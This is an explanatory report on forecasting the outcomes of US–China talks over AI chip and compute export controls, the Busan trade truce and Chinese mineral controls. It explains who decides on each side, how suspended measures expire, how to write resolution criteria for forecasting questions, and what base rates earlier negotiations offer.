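# Forecasting outcomes of US–China negotiations over AI compute and chip export controls

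## What is being negotiated, and who decides

The United States restricts China's access to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), to the machines that make those chips and, since November 2026, to large amounts of computing power rented from data centres abroad. China restricts exports of critical minerals such as gallium and the rare earths, whose supply it dominates and which American and allied factories need. The two governments bargain over these restrictions, along with tariffs, shipping fees and farm purchases, under a trade truce that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping struck in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. Forecasting the talks means estimating how likely they are to produce a stated result by a stated date, which requires knowing which restrictions are under negotiation, who can change them and when the suspended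 ones take effect again.

### Chips, machines and rented compute

Training a large AI model takes an immense number of simple calculations, and AI chips do many of them at once. Developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre and run them for weeks or months, then use more chips to run the finished model for users. This processing power is called compute, whether a company owns the chips or rents time on them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips in greatest demand. The two generations that matter in the talks are Hopper, whose most powerful chip is the H200, and its more powerful successor, Blackwell. A developer with fewer or weaker chips can still train models, but more slowly and at greater cost, and it can serve fewer customers.

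The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, gives a military reason for the controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that models trained on American chips could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim, to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, including for civilian uses. In negotiations, an official who fears only military use might agree to allow sales to vetted civilian buyers, but one who wants to preserve an American lead has little reason to.

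Controls on chips limit what Chinese companies can buy this year. Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly, by limiting what Chinese factories can produce several years on. China designs its own AI chips, but its factories need equipment from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms to make the most advanced ones in quantity.

Neither kind of control applied to Chinese companies that rented time on chips in countries such as Malaysia, because the chips never entered China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence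 to supply chips to foreign data centres that sell compute to Chinese companies on a large scale.

The controls began in October 2022, when the Biden administration started requiring licences, refused by default, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened both sets of rules in October 2023 and widened them again in December 2024, and China retaliated that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. That September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended existing restrictions to foreign firms at least 50% owned by parties on US restriction lists (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).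 China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths in October, and under the Busan truce both governments suspended their newest measures. Trump then said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS eased its policy to match in January 2026. The rule on rented compute followed ten months later. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts", but the loosening of January 2026 is a good reason not to project that trend over a period of weeks.

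### How a licence works

An export control forbids sending specified goods, software or services abroad without government permission, called a licence. An exporter looks up its chip's numbered category in the US regulations, then checks the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application, and a department that disagrees with the decision can appeal through a series of committees up to the president.

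Officials review each application under a policy that the regulations set for that kind of export, which may be a presumption of refusal, a presumption of approval or case-by-case review. By changing this policy, the government can loosen a control without removing the product from the list of controlled goods. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS did this for the H200 when it switched to case-by-case review, subject to security conditions.

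American rules also apply to goods after the first sale, covering re-export from one foreign country to another and changes of use inside a country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A decision in Washington can therefore bind a data centre in a third country (any country other than the United States and China).

A licence allows chips to be sold but doesn't require anyone to buy or ship them. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and gave no reason. Permission, orders and deliveries are separate events, and a headline about "chip sales to China" may refer to any of them.

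### Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department has formal authority over export controls. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) traces this authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the bureau change its rules without advance notice or public comment. The rule on rented compute took effect the day it was published, with a comment period afterwards. Forecasters therefore get little procedural warning of new controls or concessions.

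In November 2026, that formal authority only loosely matched who made the decisions. *Scoop*, an Axios report by Caputo and Curi (2026), cited sources who said that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's China sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. A second Axios report the same day, also titled *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronting Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over a suspected diversion of chips involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Bessent also pressed Lutnick in public, saying "Commerce has the pen," as *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 13 November. Two days later, BIS released its rule on rented compute. Its press release (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy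 staff.

The Axios accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, but the on-the-record press release is consistent with them. Together they suggest that a Commerce Secretary can delay a measure the president has approved, and that rival officials can eventually push it through despite his reluctance. A report that Trump has "approved" a measure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a rule is imminent. Bessent's role is especially hard for forecasters to interpret, since he leads the economic talks with China and perhaps has the most to gain from a deal, but also helped produce the chip rule that most endangers one.

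Trump has not consistently backed either side in his aides' dispute over chip exports. He said he understood both sides, and that "if you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. He can settle such disputes when he chooses to, and personal appeals can sway him. The easing of export controls on the H200 followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

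Other officials hold narrower powers. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, runs the investigations that can lead to new tariffs and takes part in the talks. The State Department has a role in licence reviews. The Commerce Secretary must also consult either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser before adding a country to the list of high-risk destinations, which determines where the newest controls apply. Congress does not negotiate with China, but it can write a control into law, which would prevent the president from bargaining it away by changing BIS's rules. Its committees can also demand that officials justify licences they have granted.

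### Who decides in Beijing, and what China can withhold

Xi has the final word on the Chinese side. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic talks and is Bessent's counterpart. Several bodies then carry out the results, according to the notices described in AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, announces tariff changes, the Commerce Ministry handles export controls and the lists of sanctioned foreign firms, and the Transport Ministry sets port fees. Disagreements among these bodies seldom reach the press, so a lack of reported disputes is weak evidence that they agree.

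China's strongest leverage comes from licensing mineral exports. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, germanium in fibre optics and night-vision equipment, antimony in ammunition and flame retardants, and rare earths in the magnets of motors and missiles. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, The Straits Times reports, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. In the deal that ended the trade war, China agreed to issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to National Law Review. Like the US government, China can restrict exports without announcing a ban by granting licences more slowly or to fewer buyers.

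Chinese officials can also limit demand by discouraging companies from buying American chips even when Washington permits the sale. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and officials then urged companies to avoid it. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also help shape such guidance. Officials often give it privately, so outsiders learn of it from press leaks or when expected sales don't happen. Officials discourage these purchases partly to build a market for Chinese chipmakers, so an American offer of more chips may be worth less to Beijing than American negotiators suppose.

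### What the truce suspends

Each government carries out its side of the truce through its own notices and rules, which have separate end dates. The main ones after the November 2026 extensions are as follows.

| Suspended measure | Body that suspended it | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | US Commerce Department (BIS) | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional Chinese tariff of 24% on US goods (a 10% tariff stays in force) | China's State Council | 10 January 2027 |
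| Chinese export controls on certain critical minerals, including rare earths, and related technologies | China's Commerce Ministry | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese measures against 11 US firms on its "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export-control list | China's Commerce Ministry | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese port fees on US-linked ships | China's Transport Ministry | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, with stricter checks on graphite | China's Commerce Ministry | 27 January 2027 |

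The United States has also suspended certain tariffs (IANS, *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet*, 2026) and measures against China's maritime industry. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports the extension of the maritime suspension alongside the Chinese steps.

Sources disagree on the date in the last row. The Straits Times reports that the extension for gallium and the other materials brings it into line with the measures that expire on 10 January. The Commerce Ministry's announcement, as carried in People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), gives 27 January, which is the better date to use because it comes from the ministry itself. The truce could therefore lapse on 10 January while the gallium ban stayed suspended for another 17 days. China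 also suspended only part of its 2024 order. The ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Both governments must act to keep the restrictions from returning. BIS wrote the suspension of the Affiliates Rule so that the rule comes back into force on expiry unless the bureau extends the suspension, and the Chinese suspensions also have fixed terms. Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, but China did not publish its notices until 9 November, one day before the deadline. Given that precedent, missing paperwork in the first days of January would be only weak evidence that the truce was failing.

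Most US chip controls lie outside the truce. The restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in force throughout, and the Affiliates Rule is the main technology control that Washington paused. China interprets the two leaders' agreement more broadly. Its Commerce Ministry said in November that the rule on rented compute violated their understandings, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures, but it then extended the gallium suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

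The negotiators are discussing more than another extension of the truce. After meeting He in September, Bessent spoke of seeking "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), though he did not promise one by the new deadline. The two sides have proposed a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, which they had not finalised by early November. They are separately pursuing a dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting serious incidents. They could therefore reach a broad economic agreement without changing any chip controls.

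### Dates ahead

As of 6 December 2026, the calendar holds these fixed or expected events:

- **December 2026, G20 summit in Florida.** Trump and Xi will meet for the fourth time this year, and it is the last scheduled meeting between them before the truce expires.
- **December 2026, the defence bill.** Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, usually in December, and members attach other security measures to it because it so reliably becomes law. The 2018 export-control act passed as part of one. Chip bills that do not become law before this Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
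- **By 31 December, the tariff investigation.** Greer expects to finish an inquiry into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The administration wants such tariffs to replace emergency ones that the courts struck down. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the total would not exceed the levels agreed with China, but Beijing has said that it may adjust its own tariffs in response.
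- **3 January 2027, the new Congress.** Democrats take control of both houses after their victory in the November midterm elections, and with it the committees that oversee export controls.
- **10 January, the end of the truce,** unless both governments extend it.
- **19 January, the end of public comments on the rule on rented compute.** BIS may revise the rule afterwards, and a revision would be a discreet way to make a concession.
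- **27 January, the end of the gallium suspension.**
- **17 February, the licence deadline for existing data centres.** Those that already sold large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. How BIS handles these applications will be an early measure of how strictly it means to enforce the rule.
- **Later in 2027, probably in the autumn, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership congress.** Observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term there. He has a reason to keep relations with Washington calm until then, although a leader in the middle of a purge of senior officials may also find it costly to look weak.

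## Defining the outcome before estimating it

A headline about a US–China "agreement on chips" could refer to at least six different events, some far more likely than others. Two forecasters who don't disagree about anything might give an agreement a 90% and a 2% chance because the first means another extension of the trade truce and the second means a treaty that caps computing power. Forecasters avoid this confusion by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened, before they estimate its probability. With good criteria, someone who has not followed the talks can look at the evidence and reach the same verdict as the person who wrote the question.

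### Six events that could pass for an agreement

The table gives criteria for each event. The truce has a deadline of 10 January 2027. The other five events have a deadline of 30 June 2027, an arbitrary date that leaves time for rules and shipments to follow a deal in January. Only events after 6 December 2026 count.

| Event | What must happen | Who must confirm it | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
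| Dialogue | Officials of vice-ministerial rank or above from both governments hold a meeting devoted to AI | Both governments, in official statements | A plan to meet later; a summit at which AI is one topic among many |
| Extended truce | BIS extends its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and China's Commerce Ministry its suspension of the mineral controls, each by at least 30 days | BIS and the ministry, in published notices | A spoken promise; an extension by one side only |
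| US relaxation without a joint text | BIS changes a written rule or policy so that Chinese companies can obtain chips or rented compute that it would have refused them on 6 December 2026 | BIS, in a rule or written announcement | A remark by the president; a new licence under the existing policy |
| Joint text that relaxes chip controls | Both governments publish a text that commits Washington to a specific relaxation | Both governments, by publishing the text | A promise to discuss controls |
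| Deliveries | At least 50,000 AI chips as powerful as the H200 or better enter mainland China under US licences | The seller, customs data, or two news organisations with separate sources | Orders; smuggled chips; chips that stay in Hong Kong |
| Binding, verified limit on compute | Both governments sign a text that sets a numerical cap on chips or compute and lets outsiders check compliance | Both governments, by publishing the signed text | A voluntary pledge; a hotline for AI incidents; a cap without inspections |

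These are separate yes-or-no questions, and several of the events could happen together, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. A dialogue can also take place without bringing a chip deal any closer. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, and that the US Trade Representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

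Some borderline cases need a ruling in advance. Given how late China published its last truce notices, a short overrun in January is quite possible. A reasonable rule would accept notices up to seven days late if they apply from 10 January. Non-enforcement is harder to classify because it can give exporters new freedom without changing a rule's text, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. A decision not to enforce a rule should count as a relaxation only if it is announced in writing, because outsiders cannot tell when unannounced leniency began.

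The two governments may publish separate summaries of the same deal instead of a joint text. These summaries should count as a joint text only if both contain the same commitment on chips. If BIS later issues a rule to carry out that commitment, the rule counts as part of the joint-text outcome, not as a separate relaxation without a joint text.

### The H200 from announcement to halt

Nvidia's attempt to sell the H200 in China shows how far apart these events can be. Trump made his announcement in December 2025, and case-by-case review began on 15 January 2026. Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), an analysis of a betting contract on the deliveries, lists the conditions. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not reduce supplies for American customers, and they could send China no more than half the volume they supplied at home. Independent testers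 in the United States had to certify the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and follow security procedures. Ya Libnan reports that the US government also imposed a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Octagon AI and Stan both put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, or about 750,000 in total. But no chips had reached mainland China by mid-May. Each purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, and *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how Beijing held the orders back.

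Beijing relented slightly in the summer. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told several companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running the finished models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible on 15 July.

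Nvidia's figures are the best evidence of when shipments began. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) on 26 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had shipped "Hopper 200 products" to customers based in China under US licences. They made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. The quarter ended on 26 July, according to Nvidia (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that a US trade official told a congressional hearing in mid-July that a very small quantity had already shipped. Licensed H200 shipments therefore probably began between mid-May and mid-July 2026.

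On 18 August, the Financial Times published the first report of sizeable deliveries to the mainland. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, it said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) summarises the story, which put the US limit at 100,000 chips per buyer rather than 75,000. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland and told them they could ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

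A month later, on 19 September, Stan's article in The Next Web still carried the headline claim that no chips had shipped, which Nvidia had contradicted more than three weeks earlier. The article drew on the site's earlier reporting, but further down it included the trade official's account of very small shipments. If a forecasting question had let any news article settle it, the answer that month would have depended on which article the judge read.

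Licensed sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Kress called these products "Hopper", a broader term than the one she had used in August. It could include weaker chips such as the H20, so the $2.4 billion may not all be H200 sales, though the H200 probably accounts for most of it.

The revenue also doesn't show how many chips reached the mainland. AsiaOne reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment. It also cited a price of more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at very roughly $35,000 per chip, at which $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000. The number Nvidia sold is probably higher, because the server price includes other parts and a markup for scarcity, but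 it is unlikely to be near 600,000, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong. "Several" large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which suggests a few tens of thousands on the mainland. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

When Kress announced the halt in shipments on 17 November, she also said that Nvidia had left licensed Hopper products out of its revenue guidance. The halt is much stronger evidence than the guidance, because leaving China out was a cautious accounting choice, not a prediction. In August Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the following quarter, and it then sold $2.4 billion worth.

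Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent or not. Beijing may have refused further imports, or Washington may have privately discouraged them. Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons to stop, since it could not make enough chips to meet worldwide demand and Kress had said in August that the Hopper shipments lowered its profit margins. The halt does not rule out further deliveries to the mainland, because chips already in Hong Kong could cross the border if Beijing changed its mind.

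### Multiplying the steps

A licensed delivery requires Washington to permit the sale, Beijing to let the customer buy, and the seller to ship the chips to the mainland. The chain rule of probability combines these steps:

P(delivery) = P(permission) × P(purchase allowed, given permission) × P(shipment, given both)

The second factor is the chance that Beijing allows the purchase given that Washington has already permitted it, and the third is conditional on both governments having approved it.

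Suppose that in December 2025, just after Trump's announcement, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that at least 10,000 licensed H200s will reach mainland China by the end of 2026. For illustration, she gives a 90% chance that Washington permits the sale, a 50% chance that Beijing consents if Washington does, and an 80% chance that the chips arrive in time if both agree. The chance of delivery is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%. If she had answered the easier question of whether Washington would permit the sale, her forecast would have been 90%.

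The less likely she thought a step was, the more her estimate should rise when it succeeds. If she learns only that BIS has issued the permission, the first factor rises from 0.9 to 1, and her estimate rises from 36% to 40%. If she then learns that Beijing will allow the purchases, her estimate doubles to 80%. In each case, she divides her estimate by the probability she had given that step. The January rule made headlines, but by then Beijing's consent was the more uncertain step.

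The chance of delivery can also depend on how Washington gives permission. Suppose her 90% combined a 30% chance of permission as part of a bargain with Beijing and a 60% chance of permission that Washington gave on its own. She thinks Beijing would allow purchases 80% of the time after a bargain, but only 35% of the time otherwise. Together these give the 50% she used before, since (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35) ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. If BIS now issues a rule and Beijing clearly had no part in it, her estimate of the chance of delivery falls from 36% to 28% (0.35 × 0.8), even though Washington has permitted the sale.

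Forecasters commonly misuse the formula in two ways. The first is to let the event change between steps. In 2026 Washington cleared perhaps 750,000 chips while Beijing admitted a few tens of thousands, so "purchase allowed" was true for 10,000 chips and false for 500,000. Every factor must refer to the same quantity, place and deadline. The second is to forget routes that skip a step. Smuggled chips arrive without American permission, and AsiaOne's sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. To estimate the chance that any H200 reaches China, licensed or not, a forecaster has to add the chance that chips arrive only by such routes.

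Splitting the chain into many more steps can make the forecast too low. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, so a forecaster can lower her estimate just by listing more things that could go wrong. Extra steps help only if she estimates the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded. Many of them are close to certain on that assumption.

### Three published questions

The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether the US would allow exports to China of any Nvidia GPUs (the chips Nvidia sells for AI) better than the H200 before 14 March 2026. The question attracted about 1,800 forecasters and resolved No. It worked well because it asked only about permission, and because its threshold happened to match the line that BIS drew in January, when it opened case-by-case review for the H200 but kept a presumption of refusal for stronger chips.

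Even so, the word "better" could have made the question hard to resolve. According to Octagon AI, the H200 has a total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed used in US export rules, of about 15,840 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. A new chip could beat it on one measure and trail it on the other. The evidence listed beside the question also mixed Chinese import decisions with US export decisions. It included China's block on H200 imports as a reason to expect a No, but that block doesn't prevent Washington from permitting the export of another chip and affects Washington's decision indirectly at most.

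The Metaculus question *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported to China* (Lawrence, 2023) had three parts, for 2024, 2026 and 2032. Metaculus annulled all three in March 2025, two years after the question opened, so none resolved as Yes or No. Whatever the reason for the annulment, the title is ambiguous. The 2022 controls allowed exports under licence, so a single licensed sale might count, and so might a smuggled chip. A stricter reading would require a repeal of the controls. BIS also rewrote the controls in October 2023, which left it unclear whether "covered" referred to the original list of chips or the current one. A question meant to last nine years needs to tie such terms to the text of a rule on a particular date.

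Kalshi, an American exchange for trading contracts that pay out if an event happens, offered one on whether H200s would reach China before 2027. According to Octagon AI's paraphrase of the terms, it pays out on Yes if at least one H200 physically arrives in mainland China after the contract opens and before 2027. Approvals, purchase orders and statements of intent do not count. Chips in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan count only if a listed source confirms that they later reached the mainland. The listed sources include major news outlets, Nvidia and the US Commerce Department.

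This wording separates permission from delivery, and it already covered the case of chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. For the events of 2026, the outcome depends heavily on which source is used. Nvidia's August statement would not be enough, because "customers based in China" may take delivery in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that month that chips were on the mainland, but its report relies on two unnamed people, so the exchange would have to decide whether it counts as confirmation.

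The contract has two other weaknesses. As Octagon AI paraphrases them, the terms do not require a licence, so one smuggled H200 could resolve it to Yes. Forecasters would also learn almost nothing about China's supply of compute from a Yes, because a single chip is enough. Traders could price the contract at 80% and still be nearly certain that Beijing would keep out the other 750,000.

### A checklist for writing a question

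A question about chip deliveries in 2027 that avoids these problems might be: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will at least 50,000 AI chips, each with a total processing performance of 15,000 or more, enter mainland China under US export licences?" The H200 meets the 15,000 threshold, and 50,000 chips would be more than the small number that Beijing allowed in 2026. The points below also apply to most other questions about the talks.

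- **Actor and action.** Write "BIS publishes a rule" or "chips enter mainland China". Words such as "agree", "allow" and "ease" need a named government and a visible act.
- **Technical terms.** Give a number, or refer to a rule as it stood on a stated date, so that later amendments don't change the question.
- **Quantity.** Choose an amount that would matter to the decision behind the forecast. One chip and 50,000 chips are different events.
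- **Place.** Say whether Hong Kong and Macau count, and whether the location of the chip or of the buyer's headquarters decides.
- **Dates.** Give a start date, a deadline and a time zone, then a later date by which the evidence must appear. Nvidia's first licensed shipments took place by 26 July but became public in its results only on 26 August.
- **Sources.** List them in order of authority and say which one prevails if they conflict. Decide whether a report based on unnamed officials is enough.
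- **Near misses.** Write down the three or four most likely partial results and rule on each before anyone has a stake in the answer.
- **Missing evidence.** Say what happens if nobody publishes the necessary figures. A default of No is usually better than annulment, but forecasters must then estimate the chance of public confirmation as well as the chance of the event.
- **A trial run.** Move the dates back a year and apply the wording to the H200 case. If two people disagree about whether the event happened, or when, rewrite the question.

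## Base rates from earlier talks and truces

A base rate is the share of past cases in which an event happened. It gives a forecaster a starting estimate before she looks at the details of the present talks. The natural reference class, or set of past cases, to start with is earlier talks between Washington and Beijing, although there are only about ten. Since 2025 the two governments have extended or replaced their truce at every deadline, but they have never published a joint text that relaxes a control on AI chips.

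### The record from 2018 to 2026

In the table, a result counts as kept only if the promised acts followed.

| Talks | Form of the result | Export controls relaxed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, June 2018 | Settlement between the US Commerce Department and a Chinese company | US ban on supplying ZTE | Yes |
| Phase One, January 2020 | Signed joint text | None | No: China bought 57% of what it had promised |
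| Geneva, May 2025 | Joint statement | China promised to lift its countermeasures of April | Partly: tariffs fell, but minerals flowed slowly |
| London, June 2025 | Unpublished framework | New US curbs on chip-design software and aviation goods; some Chinese curbs on magnets | Partly: Washington lifted its curbs, but Beijing issued licences slowly |
| Stockholm, July 2025 | Joint statement two weeks later | None in the statement | Yes: the tariff truce continued |
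| Madrid, September 2025 | Outline deal on TikTok | None | Yes, in January 2026 |
| Busan, October 2025 | Separate summaries | US Affiliates Rule; Chinese controls on rare earths and other minerals | Partly: the suspensions held, but rare-earth shipments stayed low |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Separate summaries | None | Partly: farm purchases fell short |
| Washington, September 2026 | Separate summaries | None new; both sides extended the Busan suspensions | Extension yes; too early for most of the rest |
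| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Separate statements | None | Nothing specific enough to check |

The ZTE case is the clearest example of a US president giving up an export control at Xi's request. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and soon halted its main operations. After Xi appealed to Trump, the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. The Senate voted to restore the ban through that year's defence bill, but the final bill left out that provision. The deal lifted one company's punishment and did not change the general rules on exports to China.

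The 2025 talks began as an effort to ease a tariff war. At Geneva in May, the United States suspended a 34% tariff for 90 days and kept a 10% tariff, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). About two weeks later, on 28 and 29 May, Washington ordered many companies to stop shipping chip-related goods, design software and aviation equipment to China, according to a timeline by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. On 31 May Trump accused China of breaking the Geneva deal, which Beijing denied. The two presidents spoke by phone on 5 June, and their officials met in London four days later. Some Chinese magnet makers then began to receive export licences.

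Talks in Stockholm in late July brought no major breakthrough, as Oman Observer's *Timeline-Trump's trade war with China in 2025* notes, but the two sides agreed to seek more time. In August the White House moved the deadline to 10 November, according to a further *Fact Sheet* (2025). Talks in Madrid in September produced an outline deal to put TikTok's American business under new owners. Two weeks later the US issued the Affiliates Rule. China announced rare-earth controls on 9 October, and Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. The Busan truce halted this exchange on 30 October. Global Business Journalism describes the truce as a pause in the trade war, not a resolution.

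Washington gave up only recent restrictions in these bargains. The ZTE ban was three months old when BIS lifted it, the curbs on design software about five weeks old, and the Affiliates Rule six weeks old. In August 2025 the United States also began to license sales of Nvidia's H20, which it had blocked in April. Oman Observer's timeline links that reversal to the talks on rare earths. None of these restrictions had lasted much more than four months, while the core controls on chips and chipmaking machines date from 2022. If the pattern holds, Washington is more likely to trade away the rule on rented compute, which will be only seven weeks old on 10 January, than the older controls. Four cases are weak evidence, though, and Washington departed from the pattern with the H200 decision, which loosened an older control.

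The 2026 summits have produced more institutions and purchase pledges than changes to export controls. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing meeting lists an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips, so its progress is weak evidence about chip controls. Officials held the board's first meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

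Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) called the outcome of the Beijing summit "a deal about the need to keep dealing". China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reported that China's Commerce Ministry said the two governments had agreed in principle to cut tariffs on equal amounts of trade, while the White House did not mention tariff cuts. The two governments left the extension of the truce and a guarantee on rare earths for later talks.

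At the Washington summit, the United States and China extended their truce by two months. They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, apparently $30 billion on each side, which would explain the $60 billion package reported later. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) also reports a farm-trade working group and Chinese purchases of American coal in 2027 and 2028, equal to roughly 2% of China's coal imports each year. The Shenzhen meeting in November added a plan to draw up an "action plan", with no details or timetable.

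### How far China met its purchase commitments

Under Phase One, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. That meant a total of $502.4 billion. China bought $288.8 billion, according to Peterson Institute for International Economics figures in The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022):

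288.8 ÷ 502.4 = 57%

The 57% figure makes the result look better than it was, because about $302.4 billion of the $502.4 billion China promised to buy over the two years would only have matched the 2017 level. China fell some $13.6 billion short of that, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, since it cut travel and disrupted trade. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, concludes that governments should not make deals they cannot fulfil when something unforeseen happens. China did carry out many of its other Phase One promises, such as changes to food-safety rules and access for foreign financial firms. The 57% figure covers only one very ambitious purchasing target in two unusual years, so forecasters should be wary of using it as a general measure of Chinese compliance.

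Compliance since Busan has varied just as much by type of promise. China is on track to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it pledged for 2026, but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rare-earth shipments also remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Busan had described China's new general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".

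The soybean pledge has a fixed annual quantity, and Chinese state companies can place the orders. Rare-earth exports depend on licenses, and officials can delay each one. Chinese imports of American chips also depend on official approvals, so the rare-earth record is the better guide to what would follow a chip deal.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters (carried by AsiaOne) that Beijing has learned not to fulfil its promises all at once. That gives it something to withhold if Washington hardens its position. If he is right, partial compliance is normal during a truce, and a shortfall in purchases is weak evidence that the truce is about to fail.

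### The AI dialogue, a result that comes easily

The AI agreement at the Washington summit shows what the two governments can settle quickly. They created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms the American account of both.

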